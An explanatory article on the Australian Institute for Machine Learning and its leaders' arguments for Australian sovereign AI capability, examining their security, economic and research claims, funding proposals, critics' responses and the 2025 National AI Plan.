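# The Australian Institute for Machine Learning on Australian AI policy and sovereign capability

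## What is AIML, and who speaks for it on policy?

The Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) is a research institute of Adelaide University in South Australia. Its staff and students work on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The institute became known for its work in computer vision, which deals with interpreting images. Two of its professors, founder Anton van den Hengel and Simon Lucey, who directed AIML from 2020 until September 2026, have also become known for arguing that Australia should build its own AI as well as buying what others make. This goal is usually called sovereign AI capability, which means a country's ability to develop, run and control AI with its own people, computing, data and models.

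The two men have made their case in the press, in reports written with others and at conferences, and van den Hengel has also made it before the Australian Senate. They did not always speak in the same capacity, and for several years van den Hengel also worked for Amazon.

### The institute

AIML grew out of the University of Adelaide's Australian Centre for Visual Technologies. In *Sovereign capability in AI is a national security issue*, van den Hengel (2023) writes that he started with a research centre of four members and had trouble convincing anyone that AI would matter. He expanded it into an institute in 2018. The South Australian government gave money and political support, but he doubts that AIML would have got off the ground without Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, and he admits the irony. He writes that no Australian company was sophisticated enough for that kind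 of research partnership.

In February 2020 the institute moved to Lot Fourteen, an innovation district in Adelaide. Technology Decisions' *Australian Institute of Machine Learning joins Lot Fourteen* (2020) described the institute as a joint venture of the state government and the university. It had 140 people when van den Hengel stepped down as director in 2020 and 166 members in April 2022. According to Adelaide University's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026), it had more than 200 researchers, students and engineers by September 2026, which made it the largest machine learning institute at any Australian university. The University of Adelaide, its original home, is now part of Adelaide University.

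The Australian Institute for Machine Learning began with computer vision, but its research is now broader. In *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact*, the institute lists work on robotics, satellite imagery, the diagnosis of endometriosis and a planning tool for maritime defence, and reports 302 publications for 2024.

Who leads it now is unsettled. Lucey stepped down on 7 September 2026 to lead a new AI venture, which the university did not name. He keeps a part-time chair, to look after his current students and grants. The university announced an international search for a successor and named no acting director. Van den Hengel appears as Chief Scientist and Founding Director on *Our people*, the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's staff page, in a version from before Lucey left. He has gone into business too. Dynamic Business' *Startup Radar* (2026) reported in November that he,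 Stephen Gould and Paul Dalby had founded an Adelaide company, Metacognition, earlier in the year. It makes software for robots and AI agents, and it has raised $15 million. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.)

### What each man stood to gain

Before becoming director, Lucey held research posts at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, the self-driving car company Argo AI and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. AIML depends on grants and partnerships. It secured more than $100 million while he was director, according to the biography issued with a talk by Lucey (2025), *Why Foundational AI Matters!*

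| Programme | Began | Amount | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre for Augmented Reasoning | 2020 | $20 million over four years | Federal Department of Education |
| Industrial AI program | 2024 | $12 million over four years | South Australian government and University of Adelaide, half each |
| CommBank Centre for Foundational AI | September 2024 | $6 million over five years | Commonwealth Bank |
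| Responsible AI Research Centre | December 2024 | $20 million | CSIRO, South Australian government and University of Adelaide |

The three programmes of 2024 add up to $38 million. AIML puts the year's total at "over $40M" in one place and "more than $33 million" in another, so any single figure is best treated as rough. The proportions are clearer, with the bank supplying about a sixth of the $38 million and governments, a government agency and the university supplying the rest.

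A national programme of AI research would therefore very probably have paid for posts and students at AIML. AIML also says that one aim of a federally funded project is to strengthen Australian AI sovereignty. The Australian Research Council gave Lucey and his colleague Ravi Garg a grant for 2026 for the project, which is on generative models for robots.

Van den Hengel's position was more complicated because he managed both a $20 million federal research investment and scientists at an American technology company. He joined Amazon as director of applied science in April 2020 and set up a research group in Adelaide, while staying on as part-time director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, according to Amazon Science's *Anton van den Hengel's journey from intellectual property law to computer vision*. He held both roles openly. The university printed the two titles side by side in *World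 class research is just one of the factors* (2021), and the note under his 2023 opinion piece gives them both. By September 2024 the trade press was calling him a former Amazon director, so he left at some point between the two articles.

It is hard to say what Amazon had to gain from van den Hengel's argument. More public money for AI training in Adelaide would have given the company more people to hire from, and AIML reports that some of its engineers and researchers had moved to Amazon by the end of 2023. But Amazon also sells computing and AI services to Australian customers, and an Australian alternative would compete with it. Lot Fourteen's *Greater investment needed in AI, robotics* (2019) shows that van den Hengel was on a panel calling for more investment in AI and robotics in November 2019, five months before he joined Amazon, so he did not get the view there. He was, however, AIML's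 director at the time, and the institute had the same interest in public funding then as it did later.

There has also been a commercial interest since 2026. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported on a Senate committee hearing where local companies and AI experts asked the government to buy from Australian firms, bypassing free trade agreements if necessary. That policy would favour start-ups such as Metacognition. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but when either man says Australia spends too little on AI research, the claim needs support from someone who would not receive the money.

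### What "sovereign AI capability" means

The definition has four parts. *People* are the researchers and engineers who can train a model, find its faults and repair them. *Computing* means data centres full of specialised chips. *Data* is the material from which a model learns, such as health records or geological surveys. *Models* are the trained systems. A country may have one of these and lack the others. If an American company builds a data centre in Sydney, the computing is in Australia, but the company still decides who may use it and at what price.

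The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) defines sovereign AI strictly. Its *Made in Australia* (2025) describes it as capability "developed, publicly owned, operated and controlled by Australians", and hosting foreign-owned data centres falls well short of that. ATSE says the country would need a skilled workforce, research, high-performance computing, shared national datasets, and commercial pathways for companies to use the results. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* lists only research and development, computing and skilled people. The federal government uses the term more loosely. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) lists "building sovereign capability in AI" alongside supporting local innovation and equipping workers and businesses, in a sentence that sets no ownership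 requirement, so supporting sovereign AI does not necessarily mean supporting public ownership.

Lucey and van den Hengel have promoted different kinds of work, and a government could fund either without the other. Van den Hengel told senators in July 2024 that Australia should create a sovereign large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and train it on Australian data. Part of his reasoning, as reported in the University of Adelaide's *'AI is the technology of our time'* (2024), was that the skill gained in building the model would stay in the country. Lucey's talk of August 2025 was about foundational AI, the study of why modern neural networks work and how to make them need less data and electricity. He presented it as a cost-effective way for Australia to lead that would also strengthen its sovereign capability.

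Both men rely on a distinction between adopting AI and creating it. A law firm that subscribes to an American chatbot adopts AI. It may save a lot of time, but it has no say in what the system learned from, what it will cost next year or whether the supplier will keep it running. Creating AI means designing and training the system, or inventing the methods behind it. Van den Hengel says technology that can be adopted from elsewhere is "derivative, and provides no competitive advantage", presumably because a rival can buy the same thing.

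The line between creating and adopting AI is blurred in practice. AIML's engineers helped the company Cropify build software that grades a sample of lentils in about 90 seconds, compared with 24 minutes by hand. The same software is creation for Cropify and adoption for a grain handler who uses it. Creating AI also does not have to mean inventing everything involved. In remarks reported in InnovationAus.com's *Lack of investment has created an 'AI cargo cult' in Australia* (2024), van den Hengel pointed out that Australia built its own electricity system with technology invented in America and Germany. As he uses the term, a language model trained in Australia with methods published abroad would count as creation.

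### Whose words are they?

Professors speak for themselves unless they say otherwise, and the record on AIML contains several kinds of statement that carry different weight.

The best evidence of AIML's position is what it publishes in its own name, such as its report on 2023 to 2025. In that report Lucey, writing as director, calls for strategic investment in universities and in small and medium-sized companies. He also describes AIML as carrying on "education and advocacy work through the Kingston AI Group", 14 professors from eight universities who have lobbied for public investment in AI since 2022. AIML calls the group an initiative of its own director, Lucey, and the director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, van den Hengel. The institute openly takes credit for the group's advocacy in general, but the detail of any one proposal belongs to the group, which has a dozen other members.

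A signed opinion piece is good evidence of what its author thinks, but it doesn't commit anyone else. Van den Hengel's 2023 article names both AIML and Amazon at the end, and reading it as AIML policy would be as odd as reading it as Amazon policy.

Joint reports need the most care when attributing views to AIML. In April 2022 AIML and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence: Your Questions Answered*. Its 16 authors included Australia's Chief Defence Scientist and a serving senator, according to the University of Adelaide's *Tech and defence experts call to build 'AI Australia'* (2022). In November 2023 AIML and ATSE published a collection of 13 essays. The summary, ATSE's *Responsible AI* (2023), includes a diagram of AI's risks and challenges from an essay by Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at the University of New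 South Wales. Publishing her essay does not mean that AIML endorsed her list of risks, or that she shares the views of Lucey, who also appears in the collection. Van den Hengel has been a Fellow of ATSE since 2020, but that does not make him an author of all its publications.

Testimony to a parliamentary committee is on the public record, and witnesses have to answer questions they did not choose. Conference remarks are looser. When van den Hengel called Australia an "AI cargo cult", waiting on the beach for other people's technology to turn up, he was trying to engage an audience, and the phrase expresses his opinion more than it makes a measured claim. In press quotations, a reporter or a university press officer has chosen which sentences to include.

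Government advisory work is the weakest evidence of a person's opinions. Lucey's seat on the AI Expert Group, which advised the federal government on guardrails from February 2024, shows that ministers wanted his expertise, but the group had 12 members and its advice cannot be traced to any one of them. It is safest to attribute statements to whoever signed or spoke them, and to attribute to AIML only what it published itself or what its director said on its behalf.

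### Main statements, 2022 to 2026

- **April 2022:** Lucey, launching the report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns of a "global arms race" in AI capabilities.
- **May 2023:** The Kingston AI Group is by now asking for $1 billion for AI research and development.
- **2023:** Van den Hengel's opinion piece calls sovereign AI capability "absolutely critical for Australia's future".
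- **November 2023:** Both men contribute to the ATSE essays on responsible AI.
- **April 2024:** The Kingston AI Group publishes *Australia's AI Imperative*, an economic report it commissioned from John Mangan.
- **July 2024:** Van den Hengel urges a Senate committee to support a sovereign language model.
- **September 2024:** Van den Hengel makes his "cargo cult" remarks at Old Parliament House in Canberra.
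- **October 2024:** Lucey discusses the role of governments in AI at the Julia Gillard Public Lecture in Adelaide.
- **August 2025:** Lucey argues for foundational AI as a cost-effective way for Australia to lead.
- **Around the end of 2025:** Lucey, in AIML's three-year report, calls for investment in universities and smaller companies.
- **September 2026:** Lucey leaves the directorship with a statement about the institute and its people, not about policy.

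## Why do AIML's leaders say Australia should build its own AI?

Simon Lucey and Anton van den Hengel have defended Australian-built AI on grounds of national security, economic growth and research opportunity. Their critics in 2026 mostly attacked the narrower idea of an Australian frontier model, meaning a general-purpose system as good as the best American ones. Most of what the two men wrote doesn't depend on having such a model, though one of Lucey's claims about security nearly does.

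### The security argument

In *What's artificial intelligence and what benefits does it deliver?*, his chapter of the April 2022 report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Lucey (2022) wrote that cybersecurity, defence and the protection of elections from disinformation increasingly depend on AI. He saw a global arms race in these fields, where "a difference of 5% in performance can have existential consequences". He doubted that Australia could compete in large weapons, but he thought it could build a world-standard AI industry focused on security. He thought such an industry would be essential in asymmetric warfare, where the two sides have very unequal forces.

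Van den Hengel argued the case at more length in 2023, in *Sovereign capability in AI is a national security issue*. His main example was Ukraine, which had built an AI platform for military intelligence. Its software analyses satellite, aerial and ground images to track troops and vehicles, and searches unencrypted radio traffic for useful information. He wrote that China was "miles ahead" of Australia, whose 2023 Defence Strategic Review mentioned AI once in 112 public pages. He also compared Australia with Singapore, which has a population not much larger than Sydney's and had put about $740 million into its national AI strategy.

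Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. Security work increasingly depends on AI, and a small gap in performance can decide the outcome.
2. Whatever Australia can buy, others can buy too, so buying it brings no advantage.
3. Imported AI may not do what Australia's forces need when they plug it in.
4. Australia therefore needs people of its own who can build AI for defence.

Lucey gives no source for the 5 per cent and doesn't say what it is 5 per cent of, so it is best read as a claim that small gaps matter. The claim about buying is too strong, because an ally may sell Australia a system that it would never sell to China, and two armies with the same software may use it with very different skill. Ukraine is better evidence, but van den Hengel himself says that it had significant help from Western allies. The example supports having engineers at home who can quickly adapt and combine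 technology, wherever it came from.

His plan for defence research supports the same conclusion. Defence staff would identify a problem in secret and write an unclassified stand-in for it, which he calls a euphemism. University researchers would solve the stand-in and publish as usual, and defence would then apply the solution to the classified problem. He thinks this is the only way to get the best people, who won't accept a ban on publishing, and he cites DARPA, the American defence research agency, as proof that open research gets results. But China can read the published papers too, so Australia's advantage would have to come from the people who did the research and from how fast its armed forces can use it.

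Tanya Monro, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, took a broader view in the same 2022 report. In *How can Australia build sovereign capability in AI*, Monro (2022) stressed the need for an Australian workforce that could do sensitive work, as well as for research, computing and data, but she also counted "the adoption and continuous upgrade of AI technologies" as part of sovereign capability. Her position was not AIML's, and it is easier to defend than a sharp division between buying and building.

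Van den Hengel raised another worry in 2022, which was more about companies than enemy states. According to the University of Adelaide, he said Australians had given their data away to "essentially three companies", which used it to recommend products. A country could share that worry and still be willing to buy its military software from the United States.

### The economic argument

Lucey, in *Innovation needs to create value*, his essay for the 2023 collection with ATSE, wrote that Australia had "a dangerous lack of economic complexity". Economic complexity is a measure of how varied and how hard to copy a country's products are. He argued:

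1. Australia lives by a "dig and ship" economy, which leaves it exposed to swings in commodity prices.
2. Its large companies avoid risk and do too little research to change this.
3. AI offers a way out, because it needs little heavy equipment, researchers can test ideas quickly, and existing industries can put it to use.
4. Companies that wait to buy AI "off the shelf" will miss the chance, so Australia must create AI as well as adopt it.

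Two statistics support the first half of this argument, but both are weaker than they look. The first is that Australia ranks 79th in the world for economic complexity, behind Chile and Kazakhstan. Lucey's source is a 2014 opinion piece published by CEDA, *For want of industry policy, our living standards*, by Goran Roos, who chaired South Australia's Advanced Manufacturing Council. Roos gives the rank without naming the index or the year, and he doesn't mention Chile or Kazakhstan. So the number was at least nine years old when Lucey used it in the present tense.

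Later figures from Harvard University's index were worse for Australia. *Australia's economic complexity ranking now behind Uganda* reported a rank of 93rd out of 133 countries, down 38 places since 1995. By June 2025 Australia was 105th out of 145. It then rose to about 74th because Harvard changed its method, not because of any great change in what Australia exports, as the Advanced Manufacturing Growth Centre's *Harvard's recalibrated Economic Complexity Index* (2026) explains. Lucey's figure of 79th is therefore roughly right again, though largely by coincidence. Chile, however, now ranks just below Australia.

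A bigger problem is that the index is based on how many products a country exports and how many other countries export the same ones. Iron ore counts as a simple product however advanced the mining, and services count for little, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *What do international indicators say about innovation?*. A successful Australian AI industry, selling software and expertise, might therefore barely change the country's ranking. Richard Holden, an economist at the University of New South Wales, called the index "a political device" in remarks carried by MacroBusiness' *Australia falls below Botswana in economic complexity* (2026), and asked whether people would rather live in Botswana or Australia. His question is a fair reply to anyone who treats the ranking as a measure of how well off a country is, but a weaker one to Lucey, who grants that Australians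 live well and worries about how long that can last.

His other statistic, which he credits to an article in the *Australian Financial Review*, is that the average company in the ASX 200, an index of Australia's largest listed companies, spends 3 per cent of its revenue on research and development (R&D), half the average for the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Any such average is shaky because most listed companies report no R&D, and the result depends heavily on whether one counts them as zero, leaves them out or uses somebody else's estimate. Howard, Pantano and Begley (2024), in *Where is Australia’s Business R&D Investment Scorecard?*, found that only 353 Australian-based companies, out of about 2,200 on the exchange, reported any R&D in 2022–23. The four big banks reported none, yet one of them, the Commonwealth Bank, is listed in a European scoreboard with €476 million of R&D in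 2021.

National statistics are a better guide, and they mostly support Lucey's claim. Business R&D was 0.9 per cent of GDP in 2023–24, compared with an OECD average of 1.99 per cent, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *National productivity won’t be boosted with flatlining business investment in R&D*. The share had not changed since 2017–18. Lucey was also right to single out big companies. Mandala (2025) found that large firms do 45 per cent of business R&D in Australia, compared with 61 per cent across the OECD, and that their spending had fallen by 24 per cent in a decade.

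AI is something of an exception. Businesses spent $668.3 million on AI research in 2023–24, up 143 per cent in two years, according to Capital Brief's *Australia's R&D investment in AI more than doubled from FY22-24*. That is still under 3 per cent of the $24.4 billion they spent on all research and development, as reported in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Research and Experimental Development, Businesses, Australia* (2025). But it shows that not all companies were waiting for foreign AI in the year that Lucey accused them of it.

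Most Australian businesses become more productive by adopting things that already exist, and only 2 per cent introduced anything new to the world in 2022–23, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The role of research and development expenditure on productivity*. Adopting is therefore normal and profitable for most firms. The department also points to evidence that firms which do research are better at adopting other people's inventions. This is probably the best support for Lucey's conclusion, but his own argument is different. He treats adopting as the thing to avoid, whereas on this argument research is worth paying for partly because it makes a country better at adopting.

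Trade in intellectual property, such as software licences and patent fees, is a more direct test of his worry than a ranking of exported goods. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources puts Australia's payments to foreigners at $13.4 billion in 2023 and its earnings at $7.9 billion. Earnings rose from about a quarter of payments in 2013 to nearly 60 per cent in 2023, though the gap in dollars still grew by about $1 billion. On this measure, Australia remains mainly an adopter but is becoming more of a creator.

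The department also lists Australia as 4th of 123 countries on an index of scientific publications. If the universities are already strong and the companies are the weak point, more money for university AI research is not the obvious solution. Lucey seems to have recognised this, as much of his essay is about connecting universities with industry, for instance by letting researchers split their time between a university and a company's AI laboratory. He also wanted governments to buy some of their AI domestically.

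Van den Hengel later made a more hopeful economic argument. In 2025 the re-elected Albanese government described sovereign capability as a source of economic security, and he responded, "We can run an export industry in processing information in Australia", as quoted in *Local tech sector buoyed by ‘sovereign capability’ focus*. This would be an alternative to exporting minerals. But a data centre in Australia can process information for foreign customers with American chips and models. Such an industry could earn export income without making Australia a creator of AI in Lucey's sense, and much of the profit would go to whoever owned the machines.

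### The research argument

Van den Hengel's third reason for building AI in Australia was that AI still had so much left to do. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, part of the 2022 report, van den Hengel (2022) described AI as very limited and called machine learning "a one-problem solution" that learned one action at a time. He wrote that a bee taken far from its hive will find food and build a nest, while a phone full of machine learning, left in a field, will run out of battery. His description was already doubtful, since Lucey's chapter of the same report mentions GPT-3, a language model that could write human-like text and computer code.

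By late 2023 van den Hengel had found an opportunity in those limits. van den Hengel, in *What are the limits of current AI*, argued that the gap between what people expected of AI and what it could do was an opening for Australia. His case has these steps:

1. AI is good with information but bad with the physical world. The robot vacuum cleaner is one of the smartest robots on sale, and most industrial robots stop at the slightest unexpected change.
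2. After ChatGPT, people want machines that they can talk to and that will then act, such as a robot that can clean up a mess in the kitchen when asked.
3. Australia has strong researchers in systems that combine vision with language. It also has vast land and expensive labour, so it has more to gain from such robots than most countries.
4. Australia should therefore invest in "embodied AI", which perceives and acts in the real world through a machine.

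This account of AI is now out of date, especially the one-problem description. Frontier models in 2026 handle a wide range of tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos is especially good at finding weaknesses in software. The remarks about robots describe the market of 2023 and are no guide to what a robot can do today. The argument can hold even though AI has improved, but only if the gap in robotics stays open long enough for Australians to help close it. Every advance made elsewhere leaves them less to do. Van den Hengel evidently thinks they can still contribute, since robots are part of the business of his new company, Metacognition.

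Van den Hengel's own examples leave a gap in his argument that good research will lead to national prosperity. Rodney Brooks, an Australian, founded the robot vacuum company iRobot with two of his students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ian Reid of the University of Adelaide co-invented the technique that lets a cheap camera map a room, and newer iRobot vacuums navigate with technology that descends from it. These are good reasons to believe that Australians can do the research, but in both cases an overseas company turned Australian talent into a product. Van den Hengel would need to show why the next invention would stay in Australia.

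Lucey's 2025 case for foundational AI starts from different limits: today's neural networks are poorly understood, expensive to run, and still prone to bias and to making things up. A country that can't afford the biggest computers can still study these problems, and demand for more efficient methods should be strong because governments and companies everywhere want to cut their emissions. This plan makes more sense for a small country than buying thousands of chips. But it has the same weakness as the robotics case, because the companies with the biggest computers can also use a more efficient method once it is published.

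### The objections of 2026

In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the controls by the start of July, but Australia had seen how easily it could lose access, which gave supporters of Australian AI a new argument. In *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, Shen (2026) replied that the episode was troubling but did not justify building a frontier model. She cited a forecast that training one would cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland had invested billions in domestic AI, but none had matched the leading American or Chinese models.

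Australia can afford a single training run. In 2025 the federal government committed more than $3 billion to rescuing steelworks and smelters, according to MacroBusiness. The record of the other countries is a much stronger reason than the price of one run to doubt that Australia could build a frontier model. Some of them are richer than Australia or started earlier, and they still fell short, presumably because a frontier developer has to keep paying for new models, chips and staff year after year. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre, cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for frontier development, which no Australian government is going to spend.

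Merchant also argues that a cheaper, weaker model wouldn't help. Importing AI costs less than building it while the United States allows access, and a model from well behind the frontier would be too weak to replace the imports if access were cut off. She thinks even $5 billion would buy Australia a model that met no strategic need. Australian-owned data centres wouldn't bring independence either, because they would still run on American-designed chips.

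She proposes "managed dependence" instead. Australia would negotiate guaranteed access with the US government, the AI companies and the firms that run data centres. In return it would offer processed critical minerals, land and energy for training new models, and help with testing those models for national security risks. The more the United States relied on Australia for these, the harder it would be politically to break the agreement. This is a serious plan, but it depends on promises from a government that had just shown it would restrict access by nationality. Merchant argues that Australia has no better choice, and for frontier models she is probably right.

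She also rejects the idea that Australia could avoid the race by pursuing a new kind of AI that needs less computing. She argues that any new approach would probably also work better with more computing and talent, and that other countries might already have taken the economic and military gains by the time it matured. This is a strong argument against expecting foundational research to make Australia independent, but a weaker one against Lucey's claim that such research is a cost-effective way to lead.

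The Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank, objects to how people frame the question. Its *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) divides AI into 103 capabilities and rates a country on each by how far it controls the capability, whether it has reliable access through partners, whether it has alternatives and whether its position gives it bargaining power. A country might reasonably depend on foreign chips while keeping firm control of its health data. The institute argues that most countries cannot lead in everything and do not need to. This counts against van den Hengel's view that adopted technology brings no advantage, but it is compatible with spending more on research if research is where Australia is strong.

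### A frontier model or a research base?

The economic argument depends on companies that make and sell things with AI, and the research argument depends on laboratories and people. Neither requires Australia to match Anthropic or OpenAI. Even van den Hengel's security article uses Singapore's $740 million as a benchmark, which is a research programme's budget and far below a frontier developer's. The sovereign language model he urged senators to support in 2024 could also be far smaller than the American ones, and building it could still train the people involved.

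Lucey's claim about a 5 per cent gap is harder to accommodate. If a gap that small can be fatal, Australia needs the best models available, and a home-grown one would trail them by much more than 5 per cent. The claim therefore supports Shen and Merchant, who want the best American systems with the least delay. AIML's side would do better to drop it and argue that different jobs need different models. A second-best model may be useless for finding software flaws before an attacker does, but a weaker model that Australians control and understand could be well worth having for sorting radio intercepts or reading satellite images, especially if the American one is switched off.

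AIML's best reply is that managed dependence also needs experts. Someone has to judge whether an imported system is safe and whether the terms on offer are good. Merchant wants Australia to gain bargaining power partly by testing frontier models, but she puts the Australian AI Safety Institute's budget at $7.5 million a year, compared with about $132 million for its British counterpart. Researchers who have trained models themselves are the obvious people to hire. They could also adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for Australian use. Merchant accepts that these models give some protection against a sudden loss of access, although they are less capable than frontier models and Australia would depend on foreign developers to keep releasing them. Shen agrees that national investment in AI builds skills and gives a country more choice, and calls both worthwhile.

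Critics can answer that this is a case for training people and doesn't solve the problem of access. A country with excellent researchers and no frontier model is still in trouble when its supplier cuts it off, and a new research centre won't change that for years, if ever. Both sides could accept a strong research base alongside negotiated access to American models, but they would still disagree about which should get the next billion dollars. Merchant has the stronger case for the next few years, because negotiating agreements takes less time than building institutions. AIML's leaders have the stronger case in the longer term, if the people Australia trains stay there.

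## What did they ask governments to do, and what happened?

Lucey and van den Hengel wanted governments to spend more on AI research, give university centres long-term funding, create national datasets and buy Australian AI. Since 2025 the federal government has started on the datasets and put money into AI companies, but it has announced nothing like the research programme they wanted. In 2026 it shifted its focus to persuading American companies to train their models in Australia.

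### Lucey's complaint in 2022

At a conference on technology in government on 12 May 2022, Lucey criticised federal spending on AI. Arboleda (2022), in *Australian Govt. not sufficiently investing enough in artificial intelligence*, wrote that Lucey had "slammed" the government for spending too little, but the remarks he quotes are milder. Lucey said that Australia had no hope of outspending the United States or China, but that most countries would envy its position in machine learning. He thought public investment would attract foreign investment. He did not name a sum, and the government lost the election nine days later.

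The one price Lucey named was the estimated US$4.6 million cost of training GPT-3, about what a small company raises in its first round of funding. He said this gave big technology firms an advantage over smaller ones. The estimate leaves out staff and failed attempts, but even with those included, the cost was small for a national government. Shen cites a forecast that a frontier model in 2027 will cost more than US$1 billion, over 200 times as much. If Australia ever had a chance to match the leaders cheaply, it was around the time Lucey spoke.

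### The Kingston group's $1 billion

In *The $1 billion dollar question*, an essay in a 2023 collection from ATSE and AIML, the Kingston AI Group described what Australia could do with $1 billion for AI research and development. The 11 contributors were Joanna Batstone, Stephen Gould, Anton van den Hengel, Sue Keay, Dana Kulić, Jie Lu, Simon Lucey, Michael Milford, Ben Rubinstein, Svetha Venkatesh and Toby Walsh.

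Most of the plan concerned universities. The group wanted a network of research and innovation centres:

- **New South Wales and the ACT:** the Australian National University, UNSW Sydney and the University of Technology Sydney
- **Victoria:** the University of Melbourne, Deakin and Monash
- **Queensland:** Griffith, Queensland University of Technology and the University of Queensland
- **South Australia:** AIML, at the University of Adelaide

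Other states might follow. AIML was the only host named in South Australia, so it would not have had to share with another host there. The group did not propose how to divide the money, but if half of it had been split equally among these four centres, AIML's centre would have received $125 million, compared with the $100 million or more that AIML secured under Lucey.

The group wanted to build local networks of universities, start-ups and established companies around the centres, with budgets committed for at least five to ten years. The long commitment is probably the most useful part of the proposal. A doctorate takes three or four years, so a four-year grant, such as the one behind AIML's Centre for Augmented Reasoning, pays for roughly one generation of students and then leaves their supervisors looking for work. The group also argued that private investors would back more AI companies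 if the government first paid to make the technology robust. It said this had happened in Silicon Valley and Israel.

The remaining money would go to shared datasets, research computing and education from primary school onwards. Health data would come first among the datasets, because Australia's public health service holds so much of it centrally.

The group gave no budget for any of these parts and did not say which should come first if the government offered less. As evidence of value for money, it cited a return of $3.30 in economic output for every dollar the Australian Research Council spends. That figure covers the council's research in general, so it doesn't show what an extra billion dollars spent on AI alone would return.

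### Was Australia spending less than others?

The group wrote that Australia had invested far less in AI than countries of similar size and wealth. Here are its figures, in Australian dollars, divided by official population estimates for the middle of 2023 (2021 for Canada):

| Spending | Total | Population | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, 2023–24 budget | about $100 million | 26.6 million | $3.76 |
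| Canada, 2021 | more than $500 million | 38.2 million | $13 |
| Singapore, over five years | about $565 million | 5.92 million | $95 |
| Kingston group's proposal | $1 billion | 26.6 million | $38 |

Singapore appears to have spent 25 times as much per person as Australia, and Canada more than three times as much. Australia probably was behind, but the multiples are not very reliable. The Australian money was to help businesses use quantum technology as well as AI, so the share for AI was smaller than the table suggests. But it was also a single budget measure and left out the research grants that universities were already receiving. Canada's money covered commercialisation, standards and talent as well as research, while Singapore's was for research and development. Singapore's total is also uncertain, since van den Hengel put it at about $740 million in his own article that year.

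The period each country's spending covers makes a bigger difference. The group gave a period only for Singapore, whose spending works out at $19 per person per year. If Canada's money was meant to last ten years, it comes to $1.31 per person per year, which is less than Australia's if Australia's was for one year.

The $1 billion also looks modest per person. Over five years it would be $7.50 per person per year, and over ten years $3.76, the same as the budget measure the group had criticised. Matching Singapore per person would have taken about $2.5 billion over five years. But population is an imperfect measure too, because a supercomputer costs the same in a small country as in a large one. In total, $1 billion was nearly twice what the group reported for Canada or Singapore.

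ATSE returned to the comparison in *Unleashing growth* (November 2025), which put Australia's investment at just over $300 million in five years. It proposed another $5 billion, with a network of regional AI hubs as the most important item. The report said in one place that leading economies had invested over ten times more *per capita*, and in another that other governments had invested more than ten times the *amount*. For a country the size of Singapore, ten times Australia's investment per person would be about $650 million, while ten times the total amount would be $3 billion.

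### Buying Australian and sharing professors

Lucey's essay in the 2023 collection proposed two cheaper ideas. One was for state and federal governments to buy "a certain percentage" of their AI products from Australian suppliers, though he didn't say what percentage. A young company needs a well-known customer, such as a government department, to build its reputation.

His example was California, where a tax credit in the early 1980s led Apple to put computers into 9,000 public schools and gave the company a foothold in education. The credit is a good example of a government helping a young technology company, but it was not a purchasing quota, because it did not require any school to buy anything.

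Under a quota, suppliers who know that a department must buy locally can charge it more, and the department may end up with a worse product than it could have bought abroad. If the product helps to decide welfare payments or medical treatment, its flaws could do real harm. It is also hard to say what counts as Australian. An Adelaide company could sell the government a chatbot that runs on an American model, and much of the money would go to the model's developer in California.

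Trade agreements are another obstacle. Australia's agreement with the United States, like several others it has signed, generally stops federal agencies from favouring local suppliers on contracts above a set value, with exceptions that include national security and small and medium-sized firms. A government could therefore reserve some trial contracts for small Australian AI companies. This would give them most of the benefit Lucey had in mind and be far easier to defend than reserving a fixed share of all AI purchases.

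The other idea, the hybrid appointment, was a request to universities and companies more than to governments. A researcher in such a post spends part of the week supervising students and the rest running a company's applied AI laboratory. Public universities can't match what companies pay top AI researchers, and Lucey thought it better to share these people than to lose them. He said the arrangement was increasingly common in the United States but fairly new to Australia. Van den Hengel had been working this way since 2020, for AIML and Amazon. Universities have to settle who owns the resulting inventions and whose interests the professor is serving, but neither problem needs a new law.

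### The National AI Plan

The Albanese government's turn to sovereign capability in 2025 pleased technology firms as well as van den Hengel, according to *Local tech sector buoyed by ‘sovereign capability’ focus*.

The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than $460 million in existing funding for AI and related work. Over $362 million of this was research grants, and the rest was for graduate training, the National AI Centre and help for small businesses adopting AI. The department didn't say what period the total covered, so it can't be compared year by year with the Kingston group's request.

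The Plan also includes $1 billion, but this is separate from the $1 billion the group asked for. It is committed through the National Reconstruction Fund, which invests in companies, and it covers a range of "critical technologies", including AI. In January 2025 the fund bought a $32 million stake in Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software reads X-rays and brain scans. Investments like this help Australian firms that already have something to sell, but they don't pay for doctoral students or a network of university centres.

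The main new measure for research was an "AI Accelerator" funding round in the Cooperative Research Centres program, which pays for partnerships between businesses and researchers. The government also promised to find out what computing Australia has and where the gaps are, and to explore opening more public datasets for training AI. It was building GovAI, a secure service in Australia where agencies can develop their own AI tools. Van den Hengel had urged senators in 2024 to support Australian-made models, but the government was still "considering the role" they might play.

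In its response on the day, *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025), ATSE welcomed the Accelerator, the $1 billion and the work on datasets, but found no commitment to the necessary investment in skills or new AI industries. Its chief executive, Kylie Walker, said "truly sovereign" capability was missing, meaning Australian tools trained on Australian data in Australian-owned facilities.

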